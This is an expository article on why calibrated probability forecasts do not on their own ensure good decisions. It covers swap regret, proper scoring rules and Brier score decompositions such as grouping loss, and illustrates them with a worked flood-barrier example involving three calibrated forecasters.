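# Why calibrated forecasts alone do not ensure good decisions

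## What is a calibrated forecast, and how does a decision-maker act on one?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as rain in Denver tomorrow or a patient's return to hospital within the month. One outcome can hardly prove the number wrong, because a 30 percent chance of rain allows for both a wet day and a dry one. Checking the number takes many forecasts. The forecasts are *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance, and the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

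The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) borrowed the idea and its standard example, a forecaster who states each day the chance of rain the next day. By then, studies had found that experienced weather forecasters were generally well calibrated, and many people considered calibration a minimum requirement for forecasters.

Calibration lets people who use forecasts take the stated probability at face value. Someone deciding whether to close a road or put up a flood barrier can treat a calibrated forecast of 0.7 as a 70% chance and work out what to do. But a calibrated forecaster can still be of very little help.

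### Inputs, outcomes and the true probability

Let $x$ stand for the inputs, meaning everything on record about a case before its outcome. Let $y$ be the outcome, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast is a function $p$ that assigns each $x$ a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1. The *true probability* is

$$p^*(x) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid x),$$

or in words, how often the event happens among all cases with exactly these inputs. Computer scientists call $p^*$ the Bayes optimal predictor.

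The true probability $p^*$ depends on which inputs $x$ includes. Adding a river gauge reading to $x$ may change the true probability of a flood, even though the river has not changed. No one observes $p^*$, because the record contains only zeros and ones. As a result, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, large errors alone do not reveal whether the events were close to random or too complicated for the forecaster's methods.

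Dawid was even more sceptical. Giving "the true probability of rain today" a meaning would require picking out a set of days identical to today in every relevant respect, and he doubted that this was practically meaningful or that two forecasters would agree on the set. Calibration appealed to him partly because it can be checked without choosing such a set. But $p^*$ is still a useful benchmark, because it marks how well anyone could do with the inputs available.

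### Calibration

A *level set* is the set of all inputs that receive the same forecast, $\{x : p(x) = v\}$. The forecast is calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it takes,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

In words, within each level set the event happens as often as forecast. The frequency of the event in a level set is also the average of the true probabilities there, so the same condition reads

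$$\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

Under this second form, calibration requires little of any single case. A forecast of 0.5 for a thousand cases can be calibrated whether every case has a true probability of 0.5 or half are nearly certain and half nearly impossible.

Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day. One may give a 60 percent chance of rain and the other 30 percent. Gopalan and Hu note that these forecasts don't contradict each other, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

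When there are more than two outcomes, the forecast is a whole distribution $q$, with one probability $q_k$ for each outcome $k$, and a level set contains all the inputs that receive that same distribution. The condition becomes

$$\Pr(y = k \mid p(x) = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every outcome } k.$$

Simeone's lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) call this *distribution calibration*. With two outcomes, it is the same as the condition above.

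Actual forecasts meet these conditions roughly at best. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 forecasts of rain, and rain followed only half of those that gave it a probability of 0.8 or more. A user with a record like that can correct for it by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of rain that has followed it in the past. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that if it rains on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, the user should treat the next forecast of 30 percent as 20 percent. This correction cannot improve forecasts that are already calibrated, even if they have other faults.

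### Acting on a forecast

A decision-maker chooses an *action* $a$ from those open to her, and then suffers a *loss* $\ell(a, y)$ that depends on the action and the outcome. (Economists usually write the same problem with a utility to maximise, which only flips the sign.) Her *best response* to a forecast $p$ is the action with the lowest expected loss if the forecast is taken as true:

$$a^*(p) = \arg\min_{a}\; \big[\, p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0) \,\big].$$

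*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as trusting the forecast as though it were $p^*$. The formula assumes that the decision-maker cares about her average loss. Simeone also considers a cautious agent who wants a result she can count on with, say, 95 percent probability. That agent can act on a set of outcomes likely enough to contain the real one, without needing the full probabilities.

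With two actions and two outcomes, the best response reduces to a single cut-off. The standard case is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event comes. Going without protection costs nothing if the event stays away and $L$ if it arrives. For a household that can put up a flood barrier for 4 and would otherwise suffer damage of 10, the losses are:

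| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | $C = 4$ | $C = 4$ |
| Do not protect | $L = 10$ | $0$ |

If the chance of a flood is $p$, protecting has an expected loss of $C$ and not protecting has an expected loss of $pL$. Protecting is better when $C < pL$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The ratio $C/L$ is the *decision threshold*. For this household it is 4/10, or 0.4. At a probability of exactly 0.4, the two actions are equally good. If protection cost more than the damage, it would never be worth buying.

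The same reasoning gives thresholds for other losses. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, being caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, and the other two outcomes have no loss. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ for carrying the umbrella and $0.9p$ for leaving it at home, so the decision-maker should carry it whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. In general, the threshold is the loss added by a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses added by a false alarm and a miss, each measured relative to the right action. In the flood problem, a false alarm adds $C$ and a miss adds $L - C$, so the threshold is again $C/L$.

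The threshold depends on the decision-maker, not the forecast. A neighbour with a cheaper barrier or a more expensive basement should act at a lower probability than this household, but both can use the same forecast.

Forecasters still use the model to judge their products, but they may search for the best cut-off instead of assuming that users should act whenever the probability exceeds $C/L$. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) covers forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead. Its probability is the share of simulated futures in which rainfall exceeds a given rate. For each ratio $C/L$, it tries every attainable cut-off and reports the value at the best one. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) also searches over cut-offs, and mentions comparing $C$ directly with $pL$ in connection with a perfectly calibrated forecast. Without calibration, that comparison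 can lead to the wrong decision. If ice forms on 60 percent of the nights with a forecast of 0.3, a road authority with a $C/L$ of 0.4 should grit on those nights, but it would not do so if it compared $C$ with $pL$.

### Regret, and two things to measure it against

*Regret* is the expected loss of one policy minus that of a stated better policy. Its value depends on which better policy is used for comparison, and two are relevant here.

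The first has access to the forecast and nothing else. Suppose the decision-maker always plays her best response. Looking back, she might find that a different fixed rule $\sigma$, assigning some action to each forecast value, would have served her better. Her *swap regret* is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*(p(x)), y)] \;-\; \min_{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(\sigma(p(x)), y)].$$

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes this as the feeling that one ought to have read the predictions differently. The name also covers a weaker notion, which Foster and Hart (2026) distinguish from this one in *Proper Calibeating*. In the weaker version, the alternative rule can only change an action by replacing every use of it with the same alternative. If the household protected at forecasts of both 0.5 and 0.7, that rule must choose the same action on both groups of days, whereas $\sigma$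 may protect at 0.7 and not at 0.5.

The other comparison is with someone who knows the true probability of each case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*(p(x)), y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*(p^*(x)), y)].$$

Calibration brings swap regret to zero in every decision problem, but the second quantity can be large even for a perfectly calibrated forecast. Much of the confusion about what calibration is good for comes from assuming that it also keeps the second quantity small.

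### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters also need a way to grade forecasts without knowing what anyone will use them for. A scoring rule $S(p, y)$ is a penalty on the forecast $p$ once the outcome $y$ is in. It is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ can expect no lower penalty from reporting anything else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[S(q, y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[S(p, y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

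The best-known proper rule is the *Brier score*, $(p - y)^2$. If the event has probability $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so the forecaster does best only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to predict anything other than what they thought. Under other schemes, they could gain by "hedging" or "playing the system". His original version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts varied between occasions and scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to give a 0.3 probability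 of rain every time, which would have scored 0.42.

Any decision problem can be used to score forecasts. If the decision-maker best-responds to the forecast, her loss can serve as the forecast's penalty: $S(p, y) = \ell(a^*(p), y)$. This is always a proper scoring rule, and Foster and Hart show that every proper scoring rule arises from some decision problem in this way. In the household's barrier decision, any forecast above 0.4 has a penalty of 4 whatever happens, and any forecast below 0.4 has a penalty of 10 after a flood and 0 otherwise. This rule is proper but crude, since it gives forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 the same penalty because the household does the same thing in both cases.

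### Three forecasters and one river

Suppose the household lives by a river where half of all days are type A, with a 0.9 chance of flood, and half are type B, with a 0.1 chance. The inputs $x$ include the type, so $p^*(x)$ is 0.9 or 0.1. The losses are those in the table above, and the threshold is 0.4.

The household can subscribe to one of three forecasters. The first says 0.5 every day. The second says 0.7 on half the days and 0.3 on the other half. Three quarters of the 0.7 days are type A, and one quarter of the 0.3 days are. This forecaster might use an instrument that identifies the type correctly three times in four. The third says 0.9 on type A days and 0.1 on type B days.

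To check their calibration, take 800 days, 400 of each type, and suppose that floods come exactly as often as expected.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Type A | Type B | Floods | Flood frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 360 + 40 = 400 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 270 + 10 = 280 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 90 + 30 = 120 | 0.3 |
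| Third | 0.9 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

In every row the last column equals the forecast. All three forecasters are calibrated, and exactly so.

The three forecasters lead the household to act differently. The first always gives a forecast of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the household raises the barrier every day, including 400 days when the chance of a flood is only 0.1. With the second, it raises the barrier only on days when the forecast is 0.7, which leaves the house unprotected on 100 type A days. With the third, it raises the barrier on every type A day and no others. In all three cases, the household follows the same sensible rule and trusts a calibrated forecaster.

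The third forecaster's forecasts contain all the information in the second's, because randomly garbling them can produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the second's. Whenever the third says 0.9, the garbled forecast is 0.7 with probability 3/4 and 0.3 with probability 1/4, and whenever the third says 0.1, those probabilities are reversed. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) calls one calibrated expert "at least as refined" as another if the other's predictions can be matched by garbling the expert's own in this way. He shows that no decision-maker would do better by hearing the less refined expert instead. The least refined expert in his ordering is what he calls the useless forecaster, who repeats the listener's own prior probability back to her. The first forecaster is useless in this sense to a household that already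 knows the river floods on half of all days.

These ideas predate the 1980s. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often they are close to 0 or 1. Dawid later remarked in passing that a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would be well calibrated. The question is how to interpret a test that all three forecasters pass perfectly, even though they are not equally useful to a household with a threshold of 0.4.

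## What exactly does calibration guarantee to someone who acts on a forecast?

All three river forecasters pass the same calibration test, so the household can treat each forecast as the real chance of a flood, and no other way of using the forecast would lower its average loss. Gopalan and colleagues call this guarantee "no regrets". They pair it with "no surprises", which means the average loss the household calculates from the forecasts equals the average loss it suffers. Both guarantees hold for every loss function, but only under conditions that short statements of the result tend to omit.

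### No better way to use the forecast

Let $\sigma$ be any policy that chooses an action by looking at the forecast and nothing else. If $p$ is calibrated, then for every loss function $\ell$ and every such policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*(p(x)), y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(\sigma(p(x)), y)].$$

The proof takes one level set at a time, as Gopalan and Hu do. Pick a forecast value $v$ and consider only the cases that receive it. The policy $\sigma$ cannot tell these cases apart, so it chooses the same action $a$ in all of them. The average loss from that action is

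$$\Pr(y=1 \mid p(x)=v)\,\ell(a,1) + \Pr(y=0 \mid p(x)=v)\,\ell(a,0) \;=\; v\,\ell(a,1) + (1-v)\,\ell(a,0).$$

The two sides are equal because calibration means the event happens in a share $v$ of these cases. The right-hand side is also what a user would calculate if she took $v$ as true. Her best response $a^*(v)$ minimizes it by definition, so no other single action does better in this level set. The same holds in every level set, and the overall loss is a weighted average across them, so no policy $\sigma$ does better overall.

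This argument uses only the average true probability within each level set, not the true probabilities of individual cases. Simeone proves the same result for any number of outcomes, with the whole predicted distribution in place of $v$.

For the household that subscribes to the second forecaster, the expected losses are:

| Forecast | Protect | Do not protect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
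| 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

The best response is to raise the barrier when the forecast is 0.7 and leave it down when it is 0.3. The two forecasts are equally common, so the average loss is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 per day. The three other possible policies have higher average losses: 4 for always raising the barrier, 5 for never raising it, and 5.5 for raising it only when the forecast is 0.3.

### Knowing the loss in advance

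The household could have calculated the figure of 3.5 before seeing a single flood, using only its own losses and how often each forecast comes up. Over the 800 days, it loses 4 on each of the 400 days with a forecast of 0.7, or 1,600 in total. On the other 400 days there are 120 floods, and it loses 10 in each, or 1,200 in total. The combined loss is 2,800, or 3.5 per day, as predicted.

The same calculation works for policies other than the best response. Never protecting has a predicted loss of 5 per day, which matches the actual loss of 4,000 from 400 floods over 800 days. The household can therefore decide in advance whether to own a barrier. With this forecaster, a barrier saves 1.5 per day on average, so it is not worth having if storing and maintaining it costs more.

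Calibrated forecasts let someone estimate the average result of acting on them before the outcomes are known. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, argue that this matters because outcomes often arrive late or never, and a hospital, for instance, may be unable to follow up all its patients. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, gives the example of a bank deciding how high a risk of default to accept. If its predicted default probabilities are calibrated, the bank can estimate its profit at each cut-off from the applications alone. Predictions that are too high make the bank underestimate its profit and lend too little, while predictions that are too low make it lend too much. But checking whether the predictions are calibrated still requires collecting outcomes, and the post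 notes that keeping them calibrated when the mix of cases changes is an open problem.

A user can have no regrets about acting on a forecast and still be surprised by her losses. Suppose floods came on 36 percent of the days when the second forecaster gave a probability of 0.3. The household would still be right to leave the barrier down, because an expected loss of 3.6 is less than 4. But it would have expected to lose only 3 per day on average.

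### Only calibrated forecasts give everyone this guarantee

The converse also holds, so a forecast is calibrated if and only if trusting it leaves no swap regret in any decision problem. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit this equivalence to work by Foster and Vohra in the late 1990s.

Gopalan and Hu prove the converse with one decision problem. The user chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and incurs the loss $(a-y)^2$, which is the Brier score. Her best response to a forecast of $v$ is to choose $v$. Suppose the event happens with frequency $q$ when the forecast is $v$. By the formula for the expected Brier score, her average loss from trusting the forecast is $(v-q)^2$ higher than it would be if she chose $q$. This difference is her regret in this level set. It is zero in every level set only if $q$ always equals $v$, which is the definition of calibration.

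A particular user may lose nothing by trusting a miscalibrated forecast. In an example from Hu and Wu, the forecast is 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half, but the event happens on 20 percent of the 0.4 days and 80 percent of the 0.6 days. Someone with a decision threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions they would make if they knew these frequencies, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the actual frequency.

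Suppose these are flood forecasts, and the household's neighbour can put up a barrier for 3 a day to prevent flood damage of 10. Her threshold for protecting is a flood probability of 0.3, so she puts up the barrier every day. This is a mistake on days when the forecast is 0.4, because leaving the barrier down would cost her only 2 on average.

### Two versions of swap regret

The neighbour's mistake also shows how the two versions of swap regret differ. The full version lets her treat each forecast separately, so her best alternative is to protect at 0.6 and not at 0.4, which costs (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 per day. She has been paying 3, so her swap regret is 0.5. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that the best alternative always comes from recalibrating, which means replacing each forecast value with the observed frequency and then best-responding to that.

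In the weaker version, the alternative rule $\tau$ depends only on the action she took:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*(p(x)), y)] \;-\; \min_{\tau: A \to A}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tau(a^*(p(x))), y)],$$

where $A$ is the set of actions. The neighbour took the same action every day, so $\tau$ has to treat every day alike. It can keep the barrier up, or it can take it down every day, which would cost (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Neither improves on 3, so her regret under the weaker version is zero. With these forecasts it would be zero for a household with any other threshold too, even though the forecasts are miscalibrated.

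Hu and Wu point out that the full version is never smaller than the weaker one, because it allows more changes. The two are equal when each forecast leads to a different action, as in the squared-error problem above, where the action is the forecast itself. The converse therefore holds for both versions, as long as "any decision problem" includes problems with many actions.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) stress in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that a user with no regret under the weaker version could not have gained by remapping her actions, but might have done better with a different policy from forecasts to actions. *External regret* is weaker still, since it compares her record only with taking one fixed action throughout. In an example from Hu and Wu, the event never happens after a forecast of 1/4 and always happens after a forecast of 3/4. These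 forecasts are badly miscalibrated, yet no user who trusts them would do better by sticking to a single action.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is about average loss, but some people care about something else. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) considers someone who judges a rule for carrying an umbrella by its worst outcome. If she leaves her umbrella at home whenever the chance of rain is small but not zero, she will eventually get wet, so by her standard she should carry it whether the chance is 1 percent or 90 percent. Similarly, a household that could not survive a single loss of 10 should raise the barrier on the 0.3 days too. The forecast is still accurate about how often those days end in a flood, but the best response, as defined here, is the wrong rule for this household.

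The loss must also depend only on the action and the outcome, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues make explicitly. Suppose that a flood causes damage of 46 on type B days but only 6 on type A days. Since 360 of the 400 floods come on type A days, the average damage is still 10. A household that uses this average will leave the barrier down on the second forecaster's 0.3 days, expecting to lose 3. But those 400 days include 90 type A floods and 30 type B floods, so its average loss is (90 × 6 + 30 × 46)/400 = 4.8. Protecting would have cost 4, so the household chooses the wrong action even though the forecast is perfectly calibrated and its figure for average damage is correct.

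The comparison covers only policies that use the forecast alone. Of the second forecaster's 400 days at 0.7, 100 are type B, on which leaving the barrier down has an expected loss of 1. A household that could recognise those days would do better to ignore the forecast on them.

The guarantee also requires that the action not change the outcome, and Simeone assumes that the agent cannot modify the environment. If a town opens a relief channel whenever the forecast is 0.7, fewer than 70 percent of those days may end in a flood. The forecast would then no longer be calibrated, even if it was before the town began acting on it.

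Finally, the guarantee is about averages. Simeone notes that acting through a calibrated predictor is generally optimal only on average, not for each observation, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading their own guarantees as promises about individual decisions. Jessica Hullman (2024), on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, points out that a doctor may have to show that she was not negligent towards a particular patient, given what was known at the time. A good average over everyone with the same predicted risk does not show this, because another calibrated model could have given this patient a very different predicted risk.

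### Is the result a tautology?

Kiyani and colleagues write that, whatever the distribution and the user's utility, "the uniformly best policy is the one that 'trusts the predictions'". They compare only policies that map predictions to actions. Hullman had already objected to a similar statement that left out this restriction and called trusting the predictions best "amongst all policies". Read literally, that statement is false for the household, which would do better with a policy that took the type of day into account.

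Hullman's deeper objection is that even with this restriction, the result can "border on tautological". If the user can decide only on the basis of the prediction, and expected value is the standard for judging those decisions, then of course a calibrated prediction is good enough to trust. She adds that this is hard to reconcile with the reasons for keeping human experts involved. People often expect a doctor to have information about the patient that the model lacks. If the doctor should simply follow the model, Hullman writes, "we could just automate things".

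The proof partly supports her view, since it takes only a few lines and the crucial step is little more than the definition of calibration. But the result has more content than "tautological" suggests, because it holds for every loss function at once and the forecaster does not need to know any of them.

A forecaster working only for the household could replace 0.7 with 0.41 and 0.3 with 0.39. The household's threshold is 0.4, so it would act as it did before. But suppose another neighbour would pay 5 for protection and also faces damage of 10. Her threshold is 0.5, so she would leave her barrier down on the 0.41 days. Floods come on 70 percent of those days, so she would lose 7 on average when she could have paid 5. The original, calibrated forecasts would have served both. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a company sells one diagnostic model to many healthcare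 providers. The providers may offer different treatments and so have different losses, and one provider's losses can change when a new treatment becomes available.

Calibration is also necessary if a forecaster wants every possible user to be able to trust the forecasts without checking them against past outcomes. Forecasters can fail to meet this requirement.

The theorem still compares the user only with people who see the same forecast and nothing more, so it does not address Hullman's point about what experts know. Calibrated forecasters can also differ in how useful they are. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* limits its comparison to forecasts that distinguish cases equally well, and finds that the calibrated ones among them lead to better decisions. Even subscribers to the first river forecaster, whose forecast is always 0.5, get both guarantees in full.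 The household knows in advance that raising its barrier every day will cost 4 per day, and it could not do better using that forecast.

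## What is lost when unlike cases share the same forecast?

With the first forecaster, the household hears 0.5 every day and pays 4 a day. It pays an average of 3.5 with the second forecaster and 2.5 with the third. The 2.5 is the average of the 4 it spends on the barrier on type A days and the average loss of 1 on type B days. The third forecaster reports the true probability, so nobody with these inputs and losses can do better than 2.5. Compared with that benchmark, the household has a regret of 1.5 a day if it trusts the first forecaster and 1 if it trusts the second, although its swap regret is zero in both cases.

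The second forecaster's regret comes from 200 of the 800 days. On 100 type B days the forecast is 0.7, and the household pays 4 to raise the barrier when leaving it down would have cost 1. On 100 type A days the forecast is 0.3, and the household leaves the barrier down and loses 9 on average when raising it would have cost 4. The household wastes 300 on the type B days and 500 on the type A days, which averages 1 per day over the 800 days.

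Calibration allows this because it only requires a forecast to match the average true probability across all the cases that receive it. The forecast of 0.7 matches the average over the 400 days, though it is wrong for each day. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. Among patients whose calibrated cancer risk is 0.6, one subgroup may consist entirely of people with cancer, while only 20 percent of another have it. If the two subgroups are the same size, their average is exactly 0.6.

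### The loss depends on the decision

Suppose the price of protection falls from 4 to 0.5. The threshold is now 0.05, below every forecast the three forecasters make, so the household raises the barrier every day and pays 0.5 whichever forecaster it uses. The table gives the average daily cost at this price and several others, with flood damage still at 10.

| Price of protection | First | Second | Third |
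|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 9.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A shared forecast does harm only when some of the cases that share it have true probabilities on the other side of the threshold from the forecast. At a price of 2, the threshold is 0.2. The second forecaster's 0.7 and 0.3 are both above it, so that forecaster is no more useful than the first. At a price of 9.5, the threshold is 0.95, so nobody should ever protect, and knowing the type of day is worth nothing.

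### Three parts of a score

A forecaster who serves many households needs a measure of this loss that does not depend on any one price. Some algebra on the Brier score gives such a measure by separating this loss from two other things that raise the score.

Let $c(x)$ be the frequency of the event in the level set that contains $x$, so that calibration means $c(x) = p(x)$. For a single case with true probability $p^*$, the expected Brier score is $(p - p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$, by the formula used earlier to show that the score is proper. The first term can be split by writing

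$$p - p^* = (p - c) + (c - p^*).$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(p-c)(c-p^*)$. Within a level set, $p$ and $c$ are constant and the average of $p^*$ is $c$, so the cross term averages to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

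Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, prove the same split for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. They replace the squared difference with the rule's *divergence*, the expected extra penalty for reporting one probability when another is true. The cross terms again cancel because an expected score is linear in the probability of the outcome.

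*Grouping loss* is the part that calibration leaves untouched. Under the Brier score it is the average variance of the true probability within level sets. For the second forecaster's 0.7 days, three quarters of the true probabilities are 0.9 and one quarter are 0.1, so the variance is

$$\tfrac34(0.9-0.7)^2 + \tfrac14(0.1-0.7)^2 = 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12,$$

and the 0.3 days give the same figure. The three forecasters' scores split as follows.

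| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the first row as an example of a perfectly calibrated forecast that discards a lot of information. They also split the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For this score, the grouping loss is the amount of information about the outcome that the inputs contain but the forecast lacks. In bits, the first forecaster's score is 1 = 0 + 0.53 + 0.47, and the second's is 0.88 = 0 + 0.41 + 0.47.

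Another forecaster is underconfident, giving 0.8 on type A days and 0.2 on type B days. These forecasts are miscalibrated, but their Brier score is 0.10 = 0.01 + 0 + 0.09, far better than the scores of the first two forecasters, who are perfectly calibrated. The household with a threshold of 0.4 would also make every decision correctly and pay 2.5 a day.

Recalibration would remove the 0.01 of calibration loss, but it cannot help with the first two forecasters. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a correction computed from the forecast alone can reduce only the calibration loss. It can even increase the grouping loss if it merges groups of cases that had different forecasts. For example, replacing both 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.5 keeps the second forecaster calibrated but raises the grouping loss from 0.12 to 0.16. Reducing grouping loss requires going back to the inputs to tell more cases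 apart. According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), Kull and Flach's advice in an earlier paper was to train a new model.

Most forecasts have some calibration loss and some grouping loss. Kull and Flach give an example with eight cases. A model assigns a probability of 0.9 to four of them and 0.3 to the other four. Two of the first four have a true probability of 1, and the remaining six have a true probability of 0.5. On Brier's original scale, which doubles the modern figures, the model scores 0.5. About 0.06 of this is calibration loss, 0.06 is grouping loss, and 0.375 is loss that no model could avoid. Recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.3 to 0.5, which lowers the score to about 0.44. It can't lower the score further because two certain cases and two with a probability of 0.5 still share the forecast of 0.75.

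### Refinement, resolution and sharpness

Meteorologists were splitting scores decades before anyone wrote about grouping loss, and their terms are still in use, with shifting meanings. In 1972 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into two parts, now usually called calibration loss and *refinement loss*:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[c(1-c)].$$

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) prove in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that, when an event has two outcomes, the loss under any proper scoring rule can be split into calibration loss and refinement loss. Refinement loss is what remains after perfect recalibration, and it equals the grouping loss plus the irreducible loss.

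Murphy published a different split in 1973. It starts from the score of someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency $\bar{y}$, and then gives credit for telling cases apart:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-\bar{y})^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

*Resolution* is the variance of the observed frequency across level sets. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the decomposition to any finite number of outcomes and any strictly proper score. In the river example, uncertainty is 0.25, and the three forecasters have resolutions of 0, 0.04 and 0.16. For each forecaster, resolution and grouping loss add up to 0.16, the variance of the true probability over all days. Resolution is the part of that variance between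 level sets, and grouping loss is the part within them. The user can act only on the variation between level sets.

Under both older splits, a forecaster scores better for telling cases apart, but Kull and Flach observe that neither split compares the forecaster with the best possible model. A refinement loss of 0.21 could belong to the second forecaster, who misses much of the difference between cases, or to a perfect forecaster on another river, where the true probability is always 0.7 or 0.3. Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise note that a Brier score of 0.15 is compatible with both ideal and poor probabilities. The newer split makes the comparison through grouping loss, but researchers can only bound or estimate this loss because it depends on $p^*$. They can measure refinement and resolution from a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes.

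Reading across fields can be confusing because the same term may refer to different quantities. Murphy used "resolution" for two different quantities in his two papers. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) treats "sharpness" as an old name for refinement loss, while *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the word for the term that Bröcker calls resolution.

Statisticians also use *sharpness* to mean how close forecasts are to 0 or 1, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster can be perfectly sharp in this sense without knowing anything about what will happen. Someone on the river who tosses a coin each morning to choose between announcing a probability of 0 and a probability of 1 has zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.5, twice that of the forecaster who always says 0.5.

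Among calibrated forecasters, sharpness is informative. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in 2007 that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Mitchell and Wallis criticised the idea, and Tsyplakov (2011) defended it in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*. He argued that a calibrated forecast's expected score equals the average score it would get if its own probabilities were true, which measures its sharpness. The sharpest calibrated forecast therefore has the best expected score, and no calibrated forecast can be sharper than the true probability. Tsyplakov conceded that the principle is awkward in practice, because perfect calibration may be out of reach and a proper score already combines calibration and sharpness. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) restates the principle with resolution in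 place of sharpness, so that it also covers forecasts that give a single number instead of a distribution.

### When one forecaster is better for everyone

A better Brier score does not guarantee a lower cost for every user. For that, one calibrated forecaster must be at least as refined as the other, in the garbling sense introduced earlier. In symbols, let $\nu_A(u)$ be how often forecaster A gives the probability $u$, and define $\nu_B$ likewise. A is at least as refined as B if there are probabilities $h(v \mid u)$ of replacing $u$ with $v$ such that, for every $v$,

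$$\sum_u h(v\mid u)\,\nu_A(u) = \nu_B(v) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_u h(v\mid u)\,u\,\nu_A(u) = v\,\nu_B(v).$$

The first equation makes the garbled forecasts as common as B's, and the second keeps them calibrated.

DeGroot and Fienberg show that this relation is a special case of *sufficiency*, an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s for comparing experiments.

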